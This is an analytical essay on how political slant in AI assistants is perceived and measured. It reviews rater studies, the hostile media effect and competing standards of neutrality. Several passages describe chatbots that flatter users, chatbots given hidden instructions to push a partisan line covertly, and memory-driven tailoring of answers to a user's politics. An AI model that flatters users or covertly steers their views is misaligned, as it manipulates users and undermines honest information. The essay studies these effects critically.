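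Publicity might also have influenced both parties. By April 2023, Musk was blaming "woke" training data for left-wing bias in AI. In April 2025, according to Shibu, Meta wrote in a note accompanying Llama 4 that all leading AI models had historically leaned left on debated topics. A Democrat who had read this could have been looking for a left lean as much as any Republican was. DiGiuseppe and Robison warned each party that ChatGPT favoured the other side, so they didn't test whether Democrats see more left slant after hearing that AI leans left.

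Publicity probably doesn't explain much of the result, though, because most people in DiGiuseppe and Robison's unwarned group still had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's politics months after both rounds of ratings. A general belief that AI leans left also can't explain why the same raters scored Gemini and o3 so differently. They didn't know which model had written which answer, so that belief should have moved every score in the same direction. The differences between models are therefore more trustworthy than the zero point.

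Raters can still guess which model wrote an answer after the names are removed. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day may recognise its phrasing, and raters knew they were reading AI output, since the researchers also asked about their interest in using the models. But if many raters had recognised the models and reacted to their owners, Democrats would probably have placed xAI's models on the right because of Musk. Instead, Democrats rated those models as the second most left-leaning. Researchers could check this directly by asking raters to guess the source of each answer and comparing the scores of those who guessed correctly with the rest.

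An answer's score may also depend on the answer beside it. If most models lean left, a neutral answer will usually appear next to a left-leaning one and may look conservative by comparison. This could explain why Gemini seemed to lean right on some or all of the three topics where it did. It probably doesn't explain the general lean to the left, because two left-leaning answers shown together should make each other look milder.

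The *Washington Post*'s 2026 audit of newer models, which didn't use partisan raters, offers a partial check on the ranking. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides 93% of the time, while GPT-5.5 gave exclusively left-leaning answers 80% of the time and Grok 4.3 did so 40%. Google's model was again the most neutral and OpenAI's the furthest left, as in the first round of ratings. DeepSeek went from near neutral in the 2025 ratings to 70% exclusively left-leaning answers, but the models and the method were both different.

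### Telling the models to be neutral

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also told models to take a neutral stance. The new answers were more likely to contain words such as "balance", "careful", "complex" and "sides". Raters saw less slant in them and thought they were better. Polarization Research Lab reports that perceived slant fell particularly sharply among Republicans, who also became modestly more interested in using the models.

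This is the study's best evidence that ratings depend on what an answer contains. The instruction changed the text but not the raters' politics or what they had heard about AI. Someone who rated answers solely on the belief that every chatbot was "woke" would have given both versions the same score.

It isn't clear which changes to the text mattered. A model told to be neutral may add the other side's best argument, or it may call the issue complex and then make the same case as before. Milder wording alone barely changed conservatives' ratings of headlines in Feroz and Kunst's experiment, so a few cautious phrases may not be enough. Researchers could test this by adding only the cautious phrases to one copy of an answer and only the missing arguments to another.

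The stronger response among Republicans fits the relative hostile media effect, since people should object less once a text stops disfavouring them. But Democrats saw less slant to begin with, so the difference could also arise because their ratings had less room to move.

None of this shows where neutral is. If raters share a skewed idea of neutral, an instruction that brings the score to zero leaves the answers skewed in the same way.

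### Do people prefer unslanted answers?

Hall also reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers much higher for quality than slanted ones. Partisans did rate answers slanted toward their own party higher than the other party's supporters did. Hall concludes that Americans on the whole don't want an assistant that echoes their politics.

This result may be partly circular, because the researchers sorted the answers by how slanted raters thought they were. If the same person rated both slant and quality, one reaction could determine both ratings. Someone who finds an answer on gun control annoying, for example, may call it biased and also give it a low mark for quality. Answers rated as unslanted would then get better quality marks even if nobody cared about neutrality. The researchers could avoid this by having one group rate slant and another rate quality.

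Stray and colleagues got a different result when they built the slant into the answers. Conservatives and liberals both liked the balanced answers, but they slightly preferred answers that argued only their own side.

The two findings may be compatible. If Hall's raters, like the participants in that study, thought a one-sided case for their own view was about as fair as a balanced account, some answers that leaned their way would have been counted as "unslanted" and raised that group's ratings. This explanation is only a guess, because approval and quality are different questions.

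The neutrality instruction provides better evidence for Hall's conclusion, because the researchers used it to change the answers and quality ratings went up. But the instruction may have improved the answers in other ways, such as by making them more thorough.

### Public perception as the standard

Hall has a reply that would make much of the argument about a shared reference point unnecessary. He argues that contested political questions have no ground truth. If so, there is no true centre for the public's idea of neutral to depart from, and an assistant that looks left-leaning to Americans of both parties is left-leaning in the only sense available.

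There is a reasonable case for judging slant by how the public perceives it. Any other standard needs someone to set it, and Hall doesn't want governments or a few technology executives to impose their worldviews on everyone else. Experts can say how a minimum wage affects employment, but not how many lost jobs a given rise in pay is worth. It also makes some sense to ask the public whether an assistant that serves them treats them fairly. The researchers make a modest claim. They told Fox Business that "the models look left-slanted to users by default", whatever the reasons.

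But Hall measures the public's view by averaging the ratings, so his standard depends on who is in the sample and how strongly each party reacts. He calls the sample representative, while Shibu describes the participants as people who used AI. If she is right, the ratings represent the views of AI users, who may differ from other Americans.

Stray and colleagues also base their standard on people's reactions, but they look for the answer to each question that gets equal approval from both sides, and as much of it as possible. On all 20 of their issues, at least one answer had approval above 0.60 from both sides. An answer that Democrats and Republicans find equally hostile could pass Hall's test with an average of zero, but it would probably fail this one because neither side would approve of it. Appealing to public perception doesn't settle which of these tests to use.

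A more basic difficulty is that publicity can change how slanted an assistant seems. If perception is the standard, DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings made ChatGPT more slanted, even though the model was the same. By that standard, a company's critics could make its product slanted just by alleging that it is.

Hall's study avoids this by counting only ratings of anonymous answers. But he argues for measuring perception because trust depends on how people experience slant. People know which assistant they are using, so a blind test moves away from that experience and closer to measuring the text itself.

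Users may not see the default answers that Hall tested, either. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's audit, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations moved its answers toward the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. If this small shift makes Democrats and Republicans happier with their answers, it would count as an improvement under a standard based on users' perceptions. Hall has said he wants to study personalisation.

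The biggest drawback of Hall's standard is that an assistant can't be right when the public is wrong. Hall accepts this and limits the standard to questions without a settled answer. In February 2024, someone asked Gemini whether Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm to society, and it replied that this was up to each person to decide. Hall calls this reply "mealy-mouthed" and argues that an assistant should state a conclusion when the evidence is overwhelming.

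Someone then has to decide which questions are settled. Hall thinks this is enormously difficult and wants companies to be open about how they do it. Companies can't rely on public perception to decide, because Democrats and Republicans often disagree about both the answer to a question and whether it is settled. If a company treats the effect of tariffs on prices as a factual question, its assistant should report the evidence even if both parties rate the answer as left-leaning. If the company treats it as a contested political question, the same ratings are a reason to change the answer.

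## Can an assistant be slanted without its users noticing?

Hall's standard relies on the public to notice slant, but people can miss it. The loyalty that makes partisans see bias in neutral text can also make them overlook bias that favours their own side.

### Slant that agrees with the reader

Feldman ran three online experiments on opinionated news for *Partisan Differences in Opinionated News Perceptions*. Audiences as a whole saw more bias in opinionated news than in ordinary news. But people who took a side on the issue saw less bias in news they agreed with than people with no side did, and the difference between them and their opponents was even larger. Feldman calls this pattern a "bias against bias", and it was especially strong in people's opinions of the host.

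Supporters saw less bias than people with no side did, so they seem to have overlooked or excused something. Without the neutral group for comparison, the whole gap between supporters and opponents could have come from opponents exaggerating.

The simple rating equation predicts this. A Democrat's loyalty moves her rating by h toward "favours Republicans". If h is 0.5 and the reference point is in the centre, she rates a left-leaning answer with a slant of −0.5 as 0, or fair, and a neutral answer as +0.5, or favouring Republicans.

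In a book chapter quoted in Big Think's *Psychology of Why the Right and the Left Believe in Media Bias*, Feldman and Matthew Nisbet warn that partisans will fail to recognise real bias when it matches what they already believe. They explain that people with strong views tend to think their own side reached its position by objective analysis and that ideology swayed the other side. An answer that repeats their side's case therefore sounds to them like a report of the facts.

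Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found the same pattern with chatbots. In three experiments, 3,285 people discussed political topics with chatbots that either validated or challenged their beliefs. They saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) calls this a "bias blind spot" and describes the two kinds of chatbot as equally biased in opposite directions.

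Short conversations with the agreeable chatbots made participants' attitudes more extreme and more certain, even though participants thought the chatbots were unbiased. Rathje and colleagues traced the change in attitudes to the chatbots' one-sided selection of facts, and participants' enjoyment to the validation. Flattery may also have made the chatbots seem fairer than if they had presented the same facts in a neutral tone.

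*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) found that most participants correctly said whether a chatbot had mostly agreed or disagreed with them. They were less accurate when it had disagreed, especially if the researchers had presented it as belonging to the participants' own political group. The paper suggests that the chatbots' respectful tone made their disagreement less obvious.

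### Chatbots with a hidden instruction

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, tested whether people notice when a chatbot has been deliberately biased. They randomly assigned 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. The biased versions had hidden instructions to respond as a "radical left US Democrat" or a "radical right US Republican", and to avoid words such as "liberal" and "conservative" that would have revealed the bias.

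In the first task, participants gave their opinions on two obscure topics, discussed them with the chatbot and then gave their opinions again. One topic was a policy conservatives tend to support, either covenant marriage, which makes divorce harder, or a foreign policy of acting without allies. The other was a policy liberals tend to support, either an old law against wildlife trafficking or zoning for apartment buildings.

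On the conservative topics, Democrats who had talked to the conservative chatbot became more supportive than those who had talked to the neutral one. The regression coefficient was 0.98, which means the odds of a larger shift toward support were about 2.7 times as high. The liberal chatbot made both parties less supportive (−0.85 for Democrats and −0.79 for Republicans). On the liberal topics, the conservative chatbot reduced support by similar amounts in both parties. The coefficients were 1.44 and 1.42, which means the odds of a larger shift away from support were about four times as high.

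The chatbots did not always strengthen people's existing views. The conservative version had no clear effect on Republicans' views of the conservative topics, and the liberal version had none on either party's views of the liberal topics. Fisher and colleagues think these views had little room left to move. On the liberal topics, even the neutral chatbot made both parties more favourable to the policies. People may have liked these policies once they heard about them, or the "neutral" version may have leaned left.

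In the second task, participants played a mayor dividing spare money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They proposed a split, discussed it with the chatbot and then made a final decision. Their splits changed most, on average, when the chatbot's politics opposed their own.

| Change in share of budget (percentage points) | Democrats with the conservative chatbot | Republicans with the liberal chatbot |
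|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans' services | +5.5 | −1.8 |

Between their first and final budgets, each group moved a little over 8% of the money toward the other party's priorities. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the changes were statistically significant for education and veterans among these Democrats, and for education and public safety among these Republicans.

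At the end of their experiment, Fisher and colleagues asked participants whether the AI models had been "biased in any way". Of the 188 people who had used a biased chatbot, 101 (54%) said yes, and the rate was the same in both parties. Some of them would probably have said yes anyway, since the paper's tables imply that 17 of the 111 people who used the neutral chatbot (15%) also called it biased. If 15% of the people who failed to notice a biased chatbot's slant also said yes, then only about 45% noticed it. The share may be even lower in everyday use, where nobody prompts people to think about bias.

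The paper does not separate people whose chatbot shared their politics from people whose chatbot opposed them. Feldman's results suggest that the first group would have been less likely to notice the slant, but this can't be confirmed from the 54% figure because it combines both groups.

One conversation in the paper shows how users can miss a slant that matches their politics. A Republican who supported apartment zoning discussed it with the conservative chatbot. The chatbot acknowledged that such zoning gives renters more options, then raised overcrowding, traffic and falling property values, attributing these worries to "some" people and to "opponents". The participant replied that it had made "some great points", and went from agreeing with the policy to strongly disagreeing. The chatbot worded its objections like a balanced summary and never told the participant to oppose anything.

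The chatbots in the budget task also seem to have differed mainly in emphasis. When Fisher and colleagues had GPT-4 label the conversations, they found no significant difference in persuasion techniques, but the conservative chatbot talked more about security, for example, and the liberal one more about fairness. A reader who sees only one chatbot's answer can't compare its emphasis with the other's.

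### Does noticing the bias help?

Fisher and colleagues report that people who recognised the bias were influenced about as much as those who didn't. Their evidence for this is weak. They caution that the sample may have been too small and that people were not randomly assigned to notice the bias.

Another problem with the test is that its regression has a single term for recognising the bias, covering users of both biased chatbots. Suppose noticing the bias halves a chatbot's influence. People who notice the liberal chatbot's bias would then end up further right than they otherwise would, and people who notice the conservative chatbot's bias would end up further left. In a single term, these opposite shifts would largely cancel out and look like no effect. The analysis should have estimated the effect of noticing separately for each chatbot.

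Experiments with warnings avoid the first problem, because researchers can randomly assign them. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, warnings that ChatGPT was biased against the participant's own party made it less persuasive. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, got a different result when 2,610 people talked to an AI system about real personal conflicts. A label saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong made it seem less objective and less trustworthy, but did not reliably reduce its influence on how right they felt or how willing they were to reconcile.

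People may find it easier to discount an opponent's arguments than a friend's. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to establish this, since one was about economics and the other about quarrels. But if it is true, a user could know that an assistant tends to take her side and still become more convinced that she is right.

### Accurate summaries with different framing

An accurate answer can still be slanted. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read about two events, the 1919 general strike in Seattle and a series of student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. Participants read either Wikipedia's summaries or one of three accurate versions by GPT-4o. For the default version, the researchers told the model only to act as a historian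 and teacher. For the other two, they gave it liberal or conservative opinions to adopt.

Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate. The scale ran from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
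| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The default summaries, for which nobody had requested a political angle, had half the effect of the deliberately liberal ones. This effect is small, putting the average reader of the default version to the left of about 56% of those who read Wikipedia instead. Shu and colleagues found no significant effect of the default version when they analyzed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, perhaps because each group was much smaller than the full sample.

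The liberal framing moved conservatives about as much as it moved liberals, so a text can influence people even when it doesn't match their politics. The conservative framing had a clear effect only on conservatives.

This is evidence of influence but doesn't prove slant, because the baseline was Wikipedia, which may not be neutral either. The results would look the same if GPT-4o's account were fair and Wikipedia's leaned right. In further tests, Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o also tended to give liberal framing to similar events, such as anti-union protests. The experiment measured readers' opinions of the issues, not of the text, so it can't show how many readers noticed the framing, though checking the facts would not have revealed it.

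### Answers that depend on who is asking

Fisher's and Shu's participants read text that researchers had arranged for them. The Algorithms+Elections Project at Princeton studied the answers people get from ChatGPT in their own accounts. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, it recruited 160 users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. The participants described their politics to the researchers, who did not pass that information on to ChatGPT.

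A browser extension then sent each question four times from the participant's account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations switched on and twice with it off. The questions covered the candidates' positions, the Trump administration, local election news and voting advice, such as whom to vote for if you care most about the cost of living. Two AI judges rated the answers from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). They received all four answers together, with no indication of which had used memory.

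ChatGPT's answers vary even under the same setting, so it was a good idea to ask everything twice under each one. An answer with memory and one without typically differed by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without memory did, or roughly 0.1 points on the judges' scale. Memory also moved answers 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's own party, on average. These results are preliminary, and the researchers say the numbers may change.

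A shift of 0.10 standard deviations is about 0.08 points. If people's ratings moved by that much and had a standard deviation of 1.5, an experiment would need more than 5,000 raters per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, so no single user could be expected to notice it.

Individual answers can change much more. For one Michigan Democrat whose main concern was protecting democracy, the judges scored ChatGPT's answer 0 without memory. With memory, ChatGPT recommended the Democratic candidate, and the answer scored −3. Only two of the 576 voting-advice answers made an outright recommendation, both with memory on. Hardly anyone would object to some of the other differences. According to the Algorithms+Elections Project, answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

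Shifting an answer toward the user's politics can make it less slanted. A Republican in Ohio who cared most about drug prices got an answer rated −1.5 without memory and 0 with it. If ChatGPT's ordinary answers lean left, as most raters thought in 2025, a small shift toward each user would make answers more balanced for Republicans and less balanced for Democrats.

The comparison may also understate how far ChatGPT adapts to its users. Even with memory off, a model often has access to a user's full name and approximate location, and people volunteer a lot about themselves. An MIT study of election answers found that models' responses tended to shift, to varying degrees, when users said things like "I am a Democrat" (as reported in Fortune, 2025).

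Users may not know what an assistant has stored about them. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Zannettou, 2026) analysed 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users and found that the system had created 96% of them without the user asking. About half contained psychological insights about the user.

### An assistant that nobody calls biased

Suppose h is 0.5 for everyone and the shared reference point is in the centre. Three invented assistants would then get these ratings from their own users.

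| Assistant | Slant of its answers | Democrats' rating | Republicans' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral with everyone | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Leans left with everyone | −0.5 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Leans toward each user's party | −0.5 for Democrats, +0.5 for Republicans | 0 | 0 |

Both parties give the third assistant a perfect score but see the neutral one as biased. An auditor who averaged all the ratings would find no difference between the two assistants, while one who reported each party separately would prefer the third. A company that trained its assistant to minimise its own users' complaints of bias would also prefer the third. It wouldn't need to intend any political tilt, because the training would reward whatever each user found fair. Rathje and colleagues' participants also preferred the agreeable chatbots and chose to use them.

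The tilt that Princeton measured in ChatGPT is about a sixth the size of the third assistant's in this example, and it came from AI judges' scores, which may not match a human scale. But the example shows that good ratings from both parties don't establish neutrality when each person rates only the answers written for them.

Blind ratings of default answers, as in the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, can't detect this tilt because the raters only see answers that weren't tailored to anyone. An auditor could instead collect personalised answers, remove private details and have supporters of each party rate the answers written for supporters of the other. Republicans would rate the answers the third assistant wrote for Democrats at −1.0, and Democrats would rate those it wrote for Republicans at +1.0. The neutral assistant would still score −0.5 from Republicans and +0.5 from Democrats,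 whichever party's supporters it was answering.

A lack of complaints is even weaker evidence of neutrality, because people who notice that an assistant favours their side may welcome it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions among people who had noticed ChatGPT's tendency to flatter and agree. About 9.5% of the discussions expressed serious concern, and about 10% were positive.

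This is a problem for the complaints channel that OMB requires of AI vendors. A federal office could receive no complaints because its assistant is neutral, because the slant is too subtle to notice, or because the assistant leans the same way as its staff. To tell these apart, the office would have to show the answers to people with different politics.

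## Is there a neutral answer to measure against?

A researcher has to know how biased a text really is before calling a reader's perception of its bias mistaken. Studies of the hostile media effect mostly avoid this requirement by comparing opposing groups' perceptions with each other.

### Three readings of the Beirut study

The results of the 1985 experiment on coverage of the Beirut massacre can be used to estimate the broadcasts' bias in three ways. Students rated the coverage on a nine-point scale, where 5 meant fair and lower numbers meant bias against Israel. The midpoint between the two partisan groups' averages is 4.8, which would make the coverage almost perfectly fair. The neutral students' average is 3.8, which indicates a lean against Israel. The average of all 144 students is about 3.9, but that depends on the sample having 68 pro-Israeli students and 27 pro-Arab ones. If those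 two numbers had been reversed, the average would have been 5.0.

How far each side misjudged the tape depends on which reading is right. If the true value is 4.8, both sides were off by 1.9 points. If it is 3.8, the pro-Arab students were off by 2.9 points and the pro-Israeli students by 0.9.

The midpoint is right only if both sides exaggerated equally. Vallone and colleagues give two reasons not to treat the neutral students' ratings as the truth. First, American opinion generally favoured Israel, so students who called themselves neutral may have been more pro-Israeli than they realised. Second, only the neutral students who knew relatively little about the conflict saw a bias against Israel. Those who knew about as much as a typical partisan gave ratings midway between those of the two sides.

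That is some support for 4.8, though the students rated their own knowledge and there were only 49 neutral students to divide. Vallone and colleagues acknowledge that they had "no measure of objective truth or fairness" and leave the question to others who might analyse the broadcasts' content. Content analysis wouldn't settle it, because someone who counted every favourable and unfavourable reference to Israel would still have to decide how many of each a fair report on a massacre would contain.

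### Two questions and six standards

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) discuss two questions a user might ask an assistant: whether human activity causes climate change, and what percentage of the budget should go to schools. The first question is factual, but the second is mostly about values, because money spent on schools can't go to hospitals or tax cuts.

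Six common standards of neutrality would accept different answers in two hypothetical disputes. In the first, one party says people are the main cause of recent warming, while the other says the causes are mostly natural. The second is about school funding, which is now 30% of the budget. One party wants 40%, the other wants to keep it at 30%, and the average citizen wants 33%.

| Standard | Climate | Schools |
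|---|---|---|
| Midpoint between the parties | People cause about half of the warming | 35% |
| Average citizen | Whatever the average citizen believes | 33% |
| Raters with no side | Whatever they rate as fair | Whatever they rate as fair |
| Politicians' language | Wording that either party would be equally likely to use | Wording that either party would be equally likely to use |
| Equal treatment | Equally good essays for and against human causes | Equally good essays for and against a bigger budget |
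| Evidence | People are the main cause | The likely effects of each option, with no recommended figure |

The midpoint between the parties is easiest to defend for the school budget, because each party gives up the same amount. But 35% is still a position that people can oppose, and Fisher and colleagues point out that moderate views are political views too. The parties can also move the midpoint by changing their demands. If the first party raises its demand to 50%, the midpoint becomes 40%, although nothing about the schools has changed. On climate, the midpoint is wrong, since the evidence that people are the main cause is overwhelming.

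If the standard is the average citizen's opinion, a party can't shift it just by making a more extreme demand. This standard is reasonable for the school budget, where the public pays and no expert can say how much education is worth, but it works badly for climate, where a popular belief can be false. Hall's standard is different because he asks people how slanted an answer looks, not what they believe.

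Raters who take no side may still share an outlook, as the neutral students in the Beirut study perhaps did. Someone with no opinion on climate change may not have followed the evidence, and may think an answer is fair if it gives both views equal space. Someone with no opinion on school funding might treat the current budget as neutral. Fisher and colleagues warn that readers may take even a plain statement that schools now get 30% as an endorsement of that figure.

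### The language of politicians

In *A Measure of Media Bias* (2005), Groseclose and Milyo tried to measure slant without asking anyone how biased the news seemed. They counted how often 20 American news outlets cited think tanks and campaign groups, and how often members of Congress cited the same groups in speeches. Members already had scores based on their votes, from about 0 (very conservative) to about 100 (very liberal). A newspaper that cited one think tank twice as often as another got the estimated score of a member of Congress who did the same.

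The average outlet scored 62.6 and the average American voter 50.1. Eighteen of the 20 outlets were left of the average voter, which Groseclose and Milyo describe as a strong liberal bias. VoxEU's *Fair and balanced after all* highlights a less publicised result, that the outlets were also between the median Democrat and the median Republican in Congress. Nineteen of the 20 fell between the party averages of 84.3 for Democrats and 16.1 for Republicans. So the same scores can show that the American press is biased or that it is moderate, depending on the standard.

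Groseclose and Milyo admit that their choice of centre is somewhat arbitrary. The average *New York Times* article was about as liberal as the average speech by Senator Joe Lieberman, who was left of centre in the Senate. Many people would call him centrist or even right-leaning by world standards, and by that standard nearly all 20 outlets in the study would be right of centre. They chose American voters as the standard partly because the outlets' main audience is American. The maker of an assistant used in many countries can't rely on that argument.

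With this method, nobody has to judge whether an article is fair, so there are no bias ratings for the hostile media effect to distort. But politicians and journalists may cite the same group for different reasons. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) scored 49.8, slightly to the right of the average voter, because conservatives often quoted its objections to a campaign finance bill. Republican senator Mitch McConnell alone made about an eighth of the citations of the ACLU in Congress, and without him its score was 55.9.

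Nyhan (2012) adds in *Does the US Media Have a Liberal Bias?* that reporters may cite a group because it employs experts. If more of the recognised experts on a subject work for groups on the left, a reporter who consults experts will look liberal. To check for this, Groseclose and Milyo had adjusted for signs of a think tank's quality, such as staff with the title "economist", and their results hardly changed. Nyhan replies that several prominent conservative think tanks copied such titles without doing the same kind of scholarship.

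Other critics doubt that the method measures bias at all. *Remarks on Groseclose’s Left Turn*, a commentary on Groseclose's later book, calls citations a highly indirect measure. It suggests checking instead whether a newspaper puts bad economic news on the front page more often when one party holds the White House. A post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, *Thoughts on Groseclose book on media bias* (2011), calls the original study interesting but questions whether it measured "an absolute level of bias".

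In *What Drives Media Slant?* (2010), Gentzkow and Shapiro measured newspapers' slant using the phrases politicians use rather than the sources they cite. In 2005, Republicans in Congress said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. A newspaper that prefers "death tax" therefore sounds more like a Republican. They scored 433 newspapers on many such phrases, and they state that the scores compare newspapers with each other, not with unbiased reporting.

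They also had to leave out the *Chicago Defender*, because its score was more than 13 standard deviations from the average. Much of that gap came from the phrase "African American", which strongly predicts liberal views when members of Congress use it. The *Defender* is a historically Black newspaper, so it had reason to use the phrase often whatever its politics.

An accurate answer about climate change could also look left-leaning. If Democrats talk about human-caused warming more than Republicans do, the answer will resemble Democratic speech. On the school budget, a phrase count might distinguish an answer that uses "investment" from one that uses "spending" without showing that both recommended 40%.

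### Equal treatment

An auditor can avoid choosing a midpoint by comparing an assistant's answers to mirrored prompts, which are pairs of requests that differ only in which political side they take. For example, an auditor might ask for one essay in favour of a bigger school budget and another against it. If the assistant writes the first but refuses the second, it has treated the two sides differently, whatever the right budget is.

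*Clash of Languages* (2026) quantifies this using a scoring guide from Anthropic. An AI judge rates how fully each response complies with the request and how much it hedges, for example by adding caveats or opposing arguments. The researchers then subtract the rating for the "pro" response from the rating for the "con" response. A positive gap means the assistant refused or hedged more on the "con" side, and zero means equal treatment. They report that models' neutrality shifts with the language of the prompt, so an audit in English may not describe the answers users get in other languages.

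The gap measures slant only if the two requests deserve the same treatment. For hedging:

gap = unequal treatment + difference in how much hedging the evidence justifies

For the school budget, the second term may be close to zero. But an essay denying that humans cause climate change needs far more caveats than one affirming it. If an assistant's hedging scores 4 out of 5 on the denial and 1 on the affirmation, an auditor who reports the gap of 3 as slant is penalising the assistant for accuracy. Another assistant could get a perfect score by arguing for the true claim and the false one with equal confidence.

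Two requests can also fail to match when both are about politicians. Fisher and colleagues describe "uniform neutrality", under which an assistant asked how it feels about Trump should express a similar sentiment as it does about Obama. This is fair only if the two presidents deserve similar assessments, and their supporters disagree about whether they do.

Even choosing the opposite request takes judgment. In the school example, one party wants to raise the budget to 40% and the other wants to leave it at 30%. An auditor who pairs an essay for an increase with an essay for a cut treats the current budget as the centre and tests a position that neither party holds.

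Auditors can partly solve this by pairing a false claim that suits the left with one that suits the right, as DiGiuseppe and Robison did with economic beliefs, and checking whether the assistant corrects both equally firmly. The auditor still has to judge whether the two claims are about equally wrong, but people in both parties can inspect that judgment.

Testing for equal treatment also misses slant in the opinions an assistant gives as its own. An assistant could write excellent essays for both sides of the school debate and then recommend 40% to anyone who asks its opinion. It would pass the mirrored test on essays, but a Republican would reasonably call the recommendation slanted.

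### When balance and accuracy conflict

Evidence is the best standard for the climate question because it doesn't depend on which party likes the answer. Nyhan cites the comedian Stephen Colbert's joke that reality has a liberal bias, and adds that in other cases it may have a conservative one. The political centre, in Nyhan's view, "has no monopoly on truth".

Groseclose and Milyo make a similar point about economic news. Suppose a newspaper under President Clinton ran as many stories calling the economy good as calling it bad. If the economy was actually better than average, they would say this seemingly balanced coverage had a conservative bias.

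When the evidence favours one side, an answer can't give both sides equal space and also represent the evidence in proportion. If nine out of ten good studies point the same way, an equal split makes the tenth look much stronger than it is. But if the answer gives that study a tenth of the space, people who agree with it will probably think the answer is unfair.

Partisans who object to supposedly neutral content are sometimes right, which complicates the hostile media effect. For example, a Democrat is right to call an answer on climate change unfair if it gives both sides equal space, because the evidence favours her side. A researcher who had labelled that answer neutral because of the equal space would count her objection as a misperception.

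Written definitions of neutrality often contain the same conflict. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of two online encyclopedias, bases its definition on Wikipedia's policy. A neutral article must present all significant viewpoints "fairly and proportionally", must not exaggerate fringe views and must not state seriously contested claims as facts. But the definition doesn't specify what a viewpoint's share of the article should be proportional to. People who deny human-caused warming would get a sentence at most if it were expert opinion, and more if it were public opinion. A claim can also be seriously contested among voters but not among scientists.

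Accuracy doesn't rule out slant, either. Groseclose and Milyo describe two stories whose facts were correct. In 2002, the *New York Times* reported that the tax authorities had increased their audits of the working poor and reduced those of people earning over $100,000. None of the outlets scored as centrist or right-leaning in their study mentioned any of these facts. The *Washington Times* reported that Congress had set aside $304,000 to restore opera houses, without adding that this was a tiny part of the federal budget. No other outlet in the study mentioned the money.

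Evidence alone can't answer the school budget question. An assistant that keeps to the evidence would describe the likely effects of 30%, 35% and 40% and decline to choose among them, which may annoy a user who asked for a percentage.

### Checking slant scores against readers

Without a neutral text to compare against, researchers often check their measures against readers' judgments. Gentzkow and Shapiro did this for the larger newspapers in their sample and found that their scores agreed with readers' opinions. Two projects from 2026 do something similar for individual news articles.

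For *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2026) hired two experts to rate 3,759 articles from very left-wing to very right-wing. They trained a language model on 3,033 of these ratings and used it to score about a million articles. On the rated articles not used for training, the model's scores correlated at .76 with the experts' average rating.

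Both experts called themselves weakly liberal, so the researchers also compared the model's ratings with those of Ad Fontes Media, a company that has one person each from the left, centre and right rate every article. The correlation across 512 articles was .83. This is good evidence that the model puts articles in roughly the right order. It isn't evidence of where neutral is, because the correlation would still be .83 if the model placed every article half a point too far to the right.

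The model also learns any errors the experts share, and it would do better on the held-out articles by reproducing those errors than by correcting them. Some of the experts' agreement came from the rating procedure. When the two disagreed about which way an article leaned, a research assistant replaced one of their ratings with his own, which raised the correlation between the two sets of ratings from .56 to .72.

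Braghieri and colleagues interpret differences in scores on their scale as differences in experts' perceptions of slant, and they state that a "moderate" article is not necessarily unbiased.

In *The Media Bias Detector*, Haider, Tohidi and colleagues (2026) do not score articles for bias, because they think an unbiased reference point is generally unavailable. Instead, they have GPT-4o rate each article's "lean", meaning how far it aligns with the views and concerns of Republicans or Democrats. They argue that readers can agree about which party an article favours even when they disagree about what a fair article would have said.

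This separates an answer's partisan lean from whether it is biased, which a bias rating mixes together. An accurate answer on climate change can lean Democratic in this sense without being biased. But a score of zero no longer means an answer is fair, and Haider and colleagues warn that a neutral stance can be biased when the facts favour one side.

Their results show how much the method matters. The *Wall Street Journal* was the most neutral of the ten outlets they studied in 2024, but Groseclose and Milyo had ranked its news pages as the most liberal of their 20 outlets, at 85.1, further left than the average Democrat in Congress. The newspaper may have changed, since the earlier figure comes from four months of 2002. But the newer result also reflects the *Journal*'s many business stories, which tend to be less partisan than political ones.

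Readers also probably can't agree on lean as easily as Haider and colleagues hope. In the Beirut study, the two sides disagreed even about how many references to Israel were favourable, which ought to be easier to agree on than fairness. Haider and colleagues had three doctoral students in communication check GPT-4o's ratings, and the students agreed with GPT-4o (an average correlation of .80) about as well as with each other (.76). The paper doesn't compare left-wing and right-wing raters, and Haider and colleagues concede that both the students and the model could be biased.

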